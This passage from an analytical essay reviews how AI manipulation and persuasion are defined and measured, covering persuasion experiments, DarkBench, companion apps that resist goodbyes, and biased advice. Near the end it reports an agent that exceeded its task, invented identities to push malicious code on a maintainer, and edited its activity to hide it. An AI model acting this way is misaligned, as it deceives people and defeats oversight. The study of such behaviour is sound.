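Some of these definitions would also cover honest statements. The definition of false urgency does not require the deadline to be false. A chatbot could appeal to guilt by correctly telling a factory owner that the factory is poisoning a river, or create doubt in the environment by warning a user that a website makes up its statistics. These labels therefore have the same fault that the example of the two collectors showed in lists of tactics, because one label can fit both a truthful statement and a fraudulent one. The definitions of appeals to fear and false promises avoid this fault by requiring exaggeration, invention or a reward that is unlikely to arrive. Evaluators could add similar conditions to the other definitions, such as requiring the guilt to be undeserved.

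Barnhill offers a more practical defence of such lists. She argues that, for many purposes in applied ethics, agreeing on a definition of manipulation matters less than identifying the feature of an influence that worries people and asking whether it is a problem. A developer can reasonably want to know how often its model gaslights users even if philosophers still disagree about what manipulation is.

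The list of eight cues omits foot-in-the-door, door-in-the-face, low-ball and legitimizing paltry contributions. Leaving out paltry contributions is easy to defend, because the phrase is harmless when an honest charity uses it, and a fraudster who uses it does wrong by deceiving donors. Low-ball is a more serious omission. Suppose a chatbot gets a customer to agree to insurance at £10 a month and only then mentions a £90 joining fee that it could have disclosed at the start. Noggle would count this as manipulation because the customer decided without knowing a fact that mattered, but no cue on the list clearly fits.

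Adding low-ball as a ninth cue would not be enough if evaluators still counted cues in each reply separately. The price and the fee come in separate replies, so a model could low-ball every customer and still score zero. Because the cues omit these four tactics, evaluators who rely on cue counts also cannot use the effect sizes that psychologists have measured for them.

### Where European law draws the line

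Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative uses of AI, but only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. El-Sayed and colleagues quote the 2023 draft of the ban, which had four conditions:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Its aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
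- As a result, someone takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm to that person or to others.

The Act passed in 2024, and Akbulut and colleagues note that the final version keeps the requirement of significant harm. The ban therefore depends on both process and outcome. A chatbot that lies to a user has damaged the user's reasoning, but the ban probably doesn't apply if the lie gets it only a penny, though it could well apply if the chatbot lies to get the user's life savings.

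The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) lists harmful manipulation as a risk. Akbulut and colleagues read both the code and the Act as defining such manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes. Their test could not show that a model had met that standard, because causing participants significant harm would be unethical. They measured smaller changes, such as participants giving up part of a bonus, and argue that small harms to individuals could add up to a large harm to society. A high count of manipulative cues is therefore not evidence of a breach of Article 5 unless there is also evidence of serious harm.

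### What a transcript can show

If a chatbot tells a user that applications for a grant close on Friday, an evaluator has to look beyond the transcript to find out whether the deadline is real. The judge that Akbulut and colleagues used handled clear examples of the cues well but borderline ones much worse, which they attribute partly to the lack of precise linguistic markers.

The philosophical accounts require information that is not in the text. To apply Susser and colleagues' account, an evaluator would need to know what the user noticed, and could interview them afterwards. Noggle's account depends on whether a fact is relevant and an emotion appropriate. Noggle admits that no procedure settles either question and that reasonable people often disagree. Even a reply containing only true statements can be hard to classify. Simon reports that models that included more facts in their answers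 were more persuasive. Including more facts could be rational persuasion at its best, but Noggle considers it manipulation to flood someone with irrelevant information so that they cannot concentrate on what matters.

On Klenk's account, the evaluator would need to know why the model chose its message. To get some evidence, the evaluator could ask the model to sell one insurance policy that suits the user and another that does not, then compare the conversations. If the pitch stays the same, the model is probably not choosing its words to show users the reasons they have.

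### When honest requests add up to manipulation

An animal shelter's chatbot might ask a user two questions about their pets, then invite them to join a mailing list, and then ask for £5 a month. Each request is honest, and the user can refuse any of them. El-Sayed and colleagues warn that long conversations let AI persuade people in small steps that they may not notice, and this sequence would be an example.

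Whether this sequence of requests is manipulative depends on the account of manipulation. The user can see each request but may not realise that the chatbot asked about their pets to make a donation more likely. For Susser and colleagues, the sequence could be manipulative if this hidden plan also exploits a weakness, such as the wish to appear consistent. The chatbot could avoid the problem by saying at the start that it will later ask for money.

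On Noggle's account, the answer depends on why foot-in-the-door works. The questions may help the user realise how much they care about animals, in which case they have learned something true and relevant. But if they donate only because stopping now would feel inconsistent, they are giving their earlier answers too much weight. Psychologists still disagree about which explanation is right, so answering this philosophical question depends partly on experiments.

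In door-in-the-face, the transcript doesn't show whether the first request is sincere. If the shelter asks for £500 and then £20, both requests are honest as long as it would gladly accept the £500. The first request is a pretence if the shelter makes it only so that £20 looks like a concession.

Repeating an honest request can also be a problem. The philosopher Michael Cholbi has observed that people whose resistance has worn down may form intentions that do not reflect their considered values. A chatbot that asks again after nine refusals could exploit this without saying anything false. But persistence is not always manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who keeps offering rational arguments to a person who has made clear that they do not want them, which is excessive but does not seem manipulative. The classification should therefore depend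 on whether the tenth request gives the user a new reason or only tires them out.

In cases like these, even someone who thinks bypassing reasoning is what makes influence wrong can use the tactics psychologists have identified to find requests that need a closer look. An evaluator who spots foot-in-the-door, for example, can ask whether the user knew where the conversation was heading and whether each step gave them a reason to agree.

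## The case for measuring what people do and leaving tactics unnamed

An evaluator has to interpret what the chatbot wrote to label a tactic or decide whether a reply bypasses someone's reasoning. Some researchers would skip that step and measure only what happens to people. On this view, if a chatbot gets 30 in every 100 customers to buy insurance they don't need, those 30 customers matter, and it makes little difference whether the chatbot appealed to fear or used a low-ball.

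The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, frames much of its work around what people do. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) summarizes two years of studies, with over 80,000 participants, as research on what AI can get people to do. Gausen's talk on the same research, *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, also defines influence by the action an AI system convinces someone to take.

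Another argument for leaving tactics unnamed is empirical. In the largest experiments, AI changed people's views mainly by giving them a lot of relevant information quickly, and the psychologists' lists have no entry for that. Muir and colleagues' list includes presenting evidence, but an evaluator using it would give the same label to a reply with one fact and a reply with ten.

### Eight instructions for changing a mind

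Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. As in the DeepMind test, participants rated a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a model tried to persuade them. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group, which here had no persuasive conversation. An effect of ten points means that the average answer moved by a tenth of the scale, not that 10% of people changed sides.

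Each model received one of eight instructions at random. The simplest was just to be as persuasive as possible. Six named a strategy: give facts and evidence, tell stories, show that other people agree, appeal to the listener's moral values, draw out the listener's views before arguing (deep canvassing), or borrow the rhetoric of parliamentary debate. The last described all six strategies and let the model choose.

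Models instructed to use facts and evidence were the most persuasive, moving people by 10.60 points, against 8.34 for models given the simplest instruction. No other strategy beat the simplest instruction by more than 1.37 points, and moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than giving the model no strategy. The comparison included at least one of the psychologists' principles, because showing that other people agree is what Cialdini calls social proof. That strategy was less persuasive than information. Tailoring the conversation to the individual, which many people fear most about AI persuasion, added less than half a point on average.

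The researchers then counted the factual claims in about 91,000 conversations. Instructions that produced more claims also tended to produce larger shifts, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim. The correlation was .76, but there were so few instructions to compare that the plausible range ran from .05 to .99. The researchers randomised the instructions rather than the number of claims, so a model told to use evidence may have become more persuasive for some other reason, such as sounding more confident.

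Hackenburg and colleagues also made models more persuasive without naming any tactic. They trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's view. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's view most. This raised the persuasiveness of two open-source models by 2.32 points on average. Nobody had told the system what kind of reply to prefer, so an evaluator with a fixed list of tactics might have had no label for the kind it learned to choose, but the effect was still measurable in people's ratings.

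The gains in persuasion came with a loss of accuracy. An automated fact-checker, whose scores agreed well with those of professionals, rated 81% of claims across all the conversations as more accurate than not. For the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, one of the most persuasive models, the share fell from 78% under the other instructions to 62% when the model was told to use facts and evidence. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims rather than the reason people were persuaded. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive.

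### Debaters, canvassers and a slower chatbot

If AI persuades by supplying information quickly, it should beat even skilled people, who cannot type as fast. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by much of the same team, tested this in four further experiments, with 18,978 conversations in which AI or people tried to persuade a total of 6,923 participants. The human persuaders included ordinary members of the public and people invited from the top tenth of a four-round persuasion tournament that the researchers ran with 1,154 entrants. The researchers also recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, and 19 professional canvassers, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations on the job. They let the debaters choose the issues and paid them to prepare. All but the ordinary members of the public competed for prizes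 of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Average shift in views (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 |
| Top tenth of the tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |

The AI models moved people by about 13 points. The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They then made 54% more factual claims, but the improvement in their results was too small to distinguish from chance.

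The AI wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. The researchers therefore limited some of the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed. The number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

This is better evidence for the information account than the earlier correlations, because the researchers assigned the limits at random. But the limits changed more than the number of claims, since shorter messages also leave less room for explanation and slow replies give the reader time to think of a counterargument. People's ratings of the conversation partly support the information account. Their ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of feeling understood and of enjoyment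 fell by about half as much.

In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, values or careful listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied on facts. This comparison is weaker, because persuaders chose their own approach and may not have described it accurately.

### Asking for money

The fourth experiment comes closest to classic compliance research. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from a UK firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. Participants talked to either a canvasser or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. A control group talked to an AI about something unrelated and then had the same choice.

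Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised about 7p more per person and the AI about 21p more, roughly three times the effect. The AI got more people to give, and donors gave larger amounts.

The main text reports no count of the tactics in either side's messages, though it would be useful to know whether the canvassers used door-in-the-face, for example, or told people that even a penny would help. It does report the AI's instructions, which were to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, and participants' ratings of seven ways their partner might have persuaded them to donate. One of these, commitment escalation, resembles foot-in-the-door because it leads someone from small commitments to larger ones. Participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven.

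Those ratings are a poor guide to which tactics the AI used. It was instructed to use only one of the seven approaches, yet it scored higher on all of them, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people may just have been reporting a general sense of having been convinced. Outside researchers cannot check by labelling the conversations themselves, because the team has published only 24 example transcripts. It keeps the rest private because many contain personal data and someone could use them to train a more persuasive model.

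The experiment shows that the AI raised more money, but not why. The team did not repeat the limits on length and speed in this setting, so the AI's advantage may have come from volume, from better facts about the charity or from a tactic nobody counted. The reason might not matter to a charity choosing between a chatbot and a canvassing firm, but it would matter to a regulator deciding whether the chatbot had treated donors fairly.

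### When good arguments and lies get the same score

Two chatbots could each shift people's ratings of a vaccination policy by ten points, one by explaining the results of medical trials and the other by inventing a death toll. An evaluator who looks only at the ratings would judge them equally good or bad.

Evaluators can reply that they should also check the facts, as both sets of experiments did. They can't leave this to the audience, because in the 2026 experiments the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. But fact-checking catches only false statements. It would miss a chatbot that truthfully tells a user how disappointed their late mother would have been, or one that floods a user with irrelevant facts, which Noggle counts as manipulation.

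The outcome measure is easier to defend when the action is harmful in itself. If a chatbot gets someone to reveal a bank password, nobody needs to know whether it used flattery or a false deadline. But failed attempts should be counted too. AISI describes an incident in the summer of 2026 in which a model working on a cybersecurity challenge went beyond its task and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The model's developer would want to know about that attempt whether or not the maintainer agreed.

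Outcome measures also don't tell a developer what to change. Researchers arrived at the information account only by giving models eight named strategies and counting the claims in their replies. With ratings alone, they would have learned that AI beats champion debaters but not that slowing it down removes the advantage. So even these experiments depend on some categories. The categories describe what the researchers asked a model to do and how much it wrote, which is easier to establish than whether a particular sentence appeals to guilt.

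### Changing a view is not the same as getting a yes

Compliance researchers have a different complaint. Most of this evidence concerns opinions about policy, and a person can come to favour prison reform without ever doing anything to support it.

The obvious remedy is to measure actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that did this with 14,779 adults in the UK. Models tried to get people to sign real petitions, which required entering a name and email address on a separate page. A control group chatted about a neutral topic and then had the same chance to sign. The persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

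These results weaken the information account. In the second experiment, the researchers compared eight strategies. Giving facts about the issue was among the best at changing people's support for the petition but the worst at getting them to sign it.

| Strategy (four of the eight) | Rise in petition signing (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All strategies available, model chooses | 23.7 |
| Making a concrete plan for when and how to act | 21.2 |
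| Commitment escalation | 20.6 |
| Facts about the issue | 16.2 |

The strategies that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures either. The correlation between the two effects was .05 across 15 conditions in the first experiment and .18 across the eight strategies in the second. With so few conditions, neither figure rules out a moderate relationship, and a true correlation of about .5 would be consistent with the first. But an evaluator could not safely use a shift in opinion to predict how many people would act.

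One explanation is that persuading and mobilising affect different people. Attitudes changed mostly among participants who did not already support the petition, who had something to learn, while signing rose mostly among those who already supported it and needed prompting to act.

The commitment-escalation instruction, which draws on Freedman and Fraser's work, was for the model to lead people from shared values to a stated intention, then to a pledge. Like DeepMind's odds ratios, its 20.6 points and its 4.4-point lead over facts about the issue reflect a whole conversation, not foot-in-the-door alone.

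The small differences between strategies give some support to leaving tactics unnamed. All eight strategies worked, and the best beat the worst by only 7.5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that getting people into the conversation may matter more than choosing the right technique. But the models in every group had instructions to get a signature, and could have used guilt or flattery whichever strategy they had been given. Experiments that vary the tactics of a deliberately manipulative agent test more directly whether the choice of tactic matters.

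### From paid conversations to ordinary life

An outcome measured in a study is useful only if it predicts what would happen outside the study. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) doubts that the outcomes measured so far do this. Linch accepts that AI beats professionals at narrow tasks in contrived settings, but estimates that its general persuasive ability is between that of an average person and an average professional. In the donation result, for example, participants were giving away fractions of a pound that they had only just been offered. Someone who gives away 40p of a bonus may not agree to give £10 a month from their bank account.

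Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if these models were as persuasive in the world as they are in experiments, we should be able to see the results, since every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use them. Tadepalli finds no evidence of such results. The likely reason, given in the post's subtitle, is that AI can win a debate but cannot make anyone listen.

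The absence of visible effects is weak evidence by itself. An election has no control group, so a shift of a point or two would be hard to trace to chatbots. Campaigns have also only begun to use the technology this way. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (October 2026) describes campaigns experimenting with AI text messages, mostly to hear from more voters and only sometimes to persuade them.

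A field experiment provides stronger evidence. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of quiet argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 points.

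The models in this experiment clearly persuaded people who sat down to a conversation about the policy, but people rarely do that in everyday use. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into such a conversation. Suppose that only one person in 20 would agree to an open conversation outside a paid study. A 21-point effect among those who took part would then average about one point across the whole population, no more than the quiet chatbot achieved.

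The effects also shrink over time. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what people gave from a new £1 bonus.

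Experiments could also understate the danger, because researchers have to treat participants ethically and fraudsters don't. Linch points to a covert study in which researchers in Zurich let GPT-4o post on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. The model posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others, and ranked at about the 98th percentile of users for changing minds. In OpenAI's tests, contractors who rated arguments of the same kind had placed it at about the 78th percentile. Because the first figure reflects changed minds and the second reflects judgements of quality, the gap doesn't show how much the lying helped.

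Fading effects also matter less for compliance than for opinion. A new view has to last until election day to change a vote, but a fraud victim has to stay convinced only until the money is sent. Kalla's experiment measured attitudes to a policy, so it doesn't show how often people would agree to a request from a chatbot they use every day.

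## The case for new categories drawn from AI behaviour

Compliance researchers mostly studied one or two requests from a person the target had never met. A chatbot that someone uses every day can influence them in ways a stranger can't. It can react when they say goodbye, bring up what upset them last month, or leave an inconvenient fact out of a summary they asked for. Some AI researchers therefore name the behaviours they see in AI systems instead of using the psychologists' lists.

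Much of this work borrows the idea of a dark pattern, a design that steers users against their own interests, such as a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny X for declining. Web researchers studied dark patterns long before chatbots became common. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) cites a crawl of about 11,000 shopping websites that found dark patterns on 11% of them.

### DarkBench

In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested 14 language models for six dark patterns. They defined each pattern, wrote prompts meant to provoke it, and had language models generate more in the same style, for a total of 660. Each tested model answered every prompt once. Three LLM judges then labelled the 9,240 replies, and human experts in dark patterns reviewed samples of the labels.

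| Category | What the judges looked for | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it | 79% |
| User retention | Trying to befriend the user, especially by misrepresenting what the chatbot is | 77% |
| Harmful generation | Producing harmful material, such as misinformation or advice on crime | 55% |
| Anthropomorphisation | Suggesting that the chatbot is a person | 35% |
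| Brand bias | Making the chatbot's own developer or products look better than rivals | 29% |
| Sycophancy | Reinforcing the user's views with even slight dishonesty | 13% |

The prompts were designed to provoke these patterns, so the 79% does not mean that models distort four in five ordinary summaries. The models are also old now. Comparisons between them are more informative, and the averages ranged from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. But even these comparisons depend on the judges, since the Gemini judge was more lenient than the other two about brand bias in Gemini models.

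The averages also combine very different behaviours. A model that writes advice for a burglar may harm the burglar's victims, but it hasn't manipulated the user, who got what they asked for. It still scores the same as a model that pretends to be the user's friend.

DarkBench's categories come only partly from watching AI systems. Kran and colleagues adapted three from earlier work on dark patterns and added three of their own, mainly by considering what a company selling chatbot subscriptions has an incentive to do. Researchers can use this approach to anticipate a behaviour before it becomes common. But Kran and colleagues acknowledge that models built for other businesses may behave differently, for instance by nagging people with notifications. DarkBench also can't show whether the patterns work. Its "user retention" category counts a chatbot's attempts to befriend users but doesn't measure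 whether they stay longer.

### When a user says goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) read companion apps' replies before naming any categories. These apps offer a continuing friendship or romance with an AI character. Users often say goodbye before they leave, especially after long conversations, so the app can detect when they are about to go.

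The researchers had GPT-4o play the user on six popular apps. In 200 conversations per app, the simulated user said goodbye after four exchanges, and the researchers recorded the app's answer. Two researchers sorted the answers into six kinds of manipulation and agreed on nearly all the labels. On five of the apps, 37.4% of answers were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, gave no manipulative answers, which suggests that companion apps don't have to behave this way.

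To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues built a chatbot and had 1,161 US adults talk to it for 15 minutes. Participants then said goodbye and received either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative replies. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Answer to the goodbye | Share of manipulative answers in the apps | Average time stayed (seconds) | Average messages sent |
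|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly farewell (control) | – | 16 | 0.2 |
| Curiosity hook: there is one more thing to say | 15.5% | 98 | 3.6 |
| Coercive restraint: grabbing the user's arm | 13.4% | 63 | 1.6 |
| Pressure to respond: complaining of getting no answer | 19.8% | 55 | 1.5 |
| Premature exit: "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% | 43 | 1.0 |
| Emotional neglect: "I need you!" | 21.1% | 42 | 0.9 |
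| Ignoring the goodbye | 3.2% | Not tested | Not tested |

All five answers kept people in the conversation longer, although the two most common in the apps worked least well. De Freitas and colleagues describe the increase in engagement as up to 14-fold. In absolute terms, the curiosity hook added about 82 seconds. Some of that may come from the choice of control, a friendly farewell, which closes the conversation, while "one more thing" leaves the other person wondering what it is. Comparing the hook with a neutral answer that also left something unsaid would show how much the hook itself adds.

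The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant had kept writing, and in about three quarters of them the participant repeated that they wanted to leave. Many kept writing only out of politeness. Questionnaires also pointed to curiosity and anger as reasons for continuing, but not to enjoyment or guilt.

In a separate experiment, people read one of these answers and imagined that it came from an app they used. Those who read the curiosity hook were no more likely to say they would quit the app or criticise it to others than those who read a neutral answer. A company that watched only for complaints would therefore miss the answer that kept people longest.

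Later research found similar behaviour in other apps. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined five companion apps, four of which De Freitas and colleagues had not covered. When the researchers said they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app, most of the characters expressed sadness or asked them to defend the decision.

### Are these old tactics with new names?

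Someone who prefers the psychologists' lists could object that "You're leaving already?" is an ordinary guilt trip. The table below matches each new category with the closest tactic on the lists by Marwell and Schmitt or by Muir and colleagues, so that readers can check this objection.

| New category | Closest older tactic | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Eliciting guilt | Closely |
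| Emotional neglect | Altruism ("Please do it for me") | Closely |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Persistence | Closely |
| Pressure to respond | Making someone feel indebted | Partly: the user owes only an answer |
| Curiosity hook | Promise | Partly: the chatbot doesn't say what the reward is |
| Coercive restraint | Threat | Partly: the chatbot can't carry it out |
| User retention | Liking | Partly: no request need follow |
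| Sycophancy | Flattery | Partly: no request need follow |
| Brand bias | **None** | – |
| Anthropomorphisation | **None** | – |
| Sneaking | **None** | – |
| Harmful generation | **None** | Not an attempt to influence the user |

The reply is largely right about goodbyes, since all six categories of goodbye tactic have at least a partial match in compliance-gaining research, but it doesn't hold for most of DarkBench. Human requesters don't need to pretend to be human, and door-to-door collectors are rarely asked to summarise documents.

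Even when an AI tactic closely matches an existing category, the category may not explain why the tactic works. An evaluator might label "You're leaving already?" an appeal to guilt, but guilt did not explain why participants stayed. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that guilt might matter more after months with a companion than after 15 minutes. If so, the label would fit only some users.

Inventing categories to cover what known ones miss can make it harder for annotators to agree. Rauh and colleagues gave their annotators a list of known dark patterns and a space for anything that did not fit. The annotators put 89 of the 276 dark patterns they recorded, almost a third, into that space. These included a character's "diary" that encourages users to confide in it and relationship levels that unlock more intimacy. Annotators disagreed about 12% of these, twice the average rate, partly because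 they also used the space for cases they were unsure of.

### Advice that contains no request

An AI system can influence a decision without asking for anything. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes an experiment in which 50 professional analysts used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to work out whether an advisory programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, and then recommended expanding the programme or ending it. They had to make four choices of method, such as how to measure productivity, and each choice was between two defensible options.

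For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The analysts did not know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to stay honest and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin report in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* that the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. When asked afterwards to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's talking points, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Wright (2026) notes in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* that analysts who had already picked the other option switched in 60% of cases.

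Both options were reasonable, so following the agent was not a mistake. The evidence that these choices changed the conclusion is also weaker. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to make a final recommendation when the agent favoured it, but with so few people the result was not statistically significant (p = .069). The analysts knew statistics rather than farming, and people with a stake in the cooperative might have argued with the agent.

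In other experiments, the advice was bad for the person who took it. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, offered participants two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund reduced the share of people who chose the better fund by almost 30 percentage points. The chatbot was just as influential when participants were told that it belonged to a bank with an interest in their choice. Human advisers whom the researchers paid to promote a fund had significantly less effect.

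People may also not notice when such advice fails them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which two AI advisers had a hidden aim of promoting poor options, such as a fitness tracker that locks the buyer into a subscription. Between 76% and 87% of participants still called these advisers helpful.

Psychologists have studied this kind of influence in people, although mostly outside the compliance literature. One well-known example is anchoring, where a number someone has just seen pulls their estimate towards it. In *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence*, Requarth (2026) recalls that estate agents' valuations followed a property's listing price even though the agents denied using it. The analysts who left Claude out of their explanations were similar. But anchoring covers only one kind of cue, and an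 adviser can also choose which options to mention, which risks to stress and when to stop.

A direct-request control doesn't work for advice either, because advice may not contain a request. Evaluators can instead randomly give the same adviser opposite leanings and measure how far people's decisions follow them. They would need to label the behaviour across many conversations, since each reply might be honest and sensible when read alone.

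### Relationships that last for months

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. The relationships lasted from a month to two years, and most participants shared parts of their chats.

Chen and Hiniker use the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for designs that exploit people's impulse to look after a relationship, for the product's benefit and at the user's expense. One participant told his AI companion that he was tired of studying. It replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he found himself asking what was worrying it. Another participant's companion repeatedly asked her whether she really loved him.

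In the worst case, an AI companion threatened suicide when a woman tried to leave. Marwell and Schmitt's list would class this as a "threat", but their example is a parent threatening to take away the car. It is also unclear whether the company designed the behaviour. Another user had based the character on a figure in a book who had a mental illness, so the model may have been acting out that role. The label "deceptive design" could therefore mislead a regulator about who was responsible.

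Compliance experiments offer little guidance on relationships like these. Freedman and Fraser waited two weeks between the road-safety sign and the billboard, and most researchers wait far less. Older lists include tactics that people use on family and partners, such as reminding someone of a debt, but mostly without measured effects. De Freitas and colleagues found that the curiosity hook worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15, but this doesn't show what happens after a year.

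Chen and Hiniker recruited partly by contacting people who had posted about their AI relationships, so their participants may have had unusually intense experiences. By contrast, a trial summarised in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) assigned 183 people to either chat with an AI companion or play word games daily for 21 days. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming. But people assigned to a companion may form weaker attachments than those who seek one out. To study the second group, evaluators could follow new users from the day they sign up and record what the app does when they first try to leave.

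### Agreement and flattery as a default

The psychologist Edward Jones, who studied ingratiation in the 1960s, described several ways people make themselves liked, including paying compliments, agreeing with the other person's opinions and doing favours. He also noticed that the more a flatterer has to gain, the more suspicious the flattery looks. For example, an employee who praises the boss's jokes the day before pay reviews may do worse than one who says nothing.

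Ingratiation research fits a chatbot that compliments someone and then asks them to subscribe better than one that constantly agrees with users and asks for nothing. De Freitas and colleagues trace this second behaviour to training on users' preferences, which rewards replies that people like. The flattery isn't tied to a particular request, so there is no obvious moment at which a user would become suspicious. Jones's dilemma may also protect people less than it does with a human flatterer, because a chatbot doesn't seem to have anything to gain.

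Users can gradually become more dependent on an AI companion without being asked to do anything, as two of Chen and Hiniker's participants did. One told her companion that she gave up easily when things got hard. It answered that retreating was a smart way to protect herself, and she came to trust it more and ask for its judgement more often. The other went to her companion with complaints about her boyfriend because it always took her side.

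Serious cases seem to be rare but hard to detect from user feedback. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* reports on an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, which found signs that the chat had distorted the user's view of reality in about one in 1,300 and their actions in about one in 6,000. Users sometimes rated such conversations positively.

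DarkBench's sycophancy category sensibly covers agreement only when it is at least slightly dishonest, since a chatbot should agree with users who are right. Evaluators could distinguish honest from sycophantic agreement by asking a model the same question twice, once as a user who believes the answer is yes and once as a user who believes it is no. If the model agrees with both users, at least one of those answers is sycophantic.

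### Tailoring to the person

Good salespeople tailor what they say to the customer, but the lists of compliance-gaining tactics have no separate entry for tailoring because anyone can tailor any tactic. An appeal to fear is still an appeal to fear even if the speaker bases it on what frightens the listener. Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring added little to political persuasion, which might be another reason not to give it a category.

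Tailoring is more worrying when it targets a person's weakness than when it selects an argument they would find relevant. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* considers chatbots that a website's owner has set up to exploit vulnerable customers. The customer sees fluent advice but not the owner's instructions. A shop's chatbot might recommend the standard warranty to most people but push an expensive one on a customer who mentions being recently widowed and anxious about money. Each recommendation could look harmless to an evaluator who read it in isolation.

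Teaching people to recognise manipulation may not protect them from it. *AI Watchdog* (2026), which proposes tools to warn users about manipulation, cites evidence that people who recognise a manipulative design still report being influenced by it.

It makes more sense to treat tailoring as a property of a tactic than as a separate tactic. An evaluator could send the warranty chatbot pairs of customers who differ only in whether they mention a bereavement, and compare the advice they get. If the bereaved customers hear more about disasters and pay more, the evaluator can label the tactic an appeal to fear and record that the chatbot aimed it at a vulnerable group.

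### Invented supporters and a request for access

The incident mentioned earlier, in which a model working on a cybersecurity challenge tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, shows two more gaps. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes how an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 proposed a change to the project's code, invented several online identities and used them to press a human maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the change.

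Inventing people who back the same change is social proof, and using them to push the maintainer is what Muir and colleagues call peer pressure. DeepMind's cue for social conformity pressure would also apply. But none of these labels covers the main deception, that the apparent group was a single agent. Editing the earlier activity has no label on the lists because it wasn't a message to anyone.

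Psychologists have long used false social proof in experiments. In Solomon Asch's studies in the 1950s, a group of actors gave the same wrong answer about the length of a line, and real participants went along with them about a third of the time. This suggests that invented supporters can be effective. But Asch had to recruit and rehearse his actors, whereas an agent can create new identities in minutes and keep them active for weeks. Software maintainers, unlike Asch's participants, can check a stranger's past work. Evaluators would need to log how many accounts an agent controls and what it says through each one.

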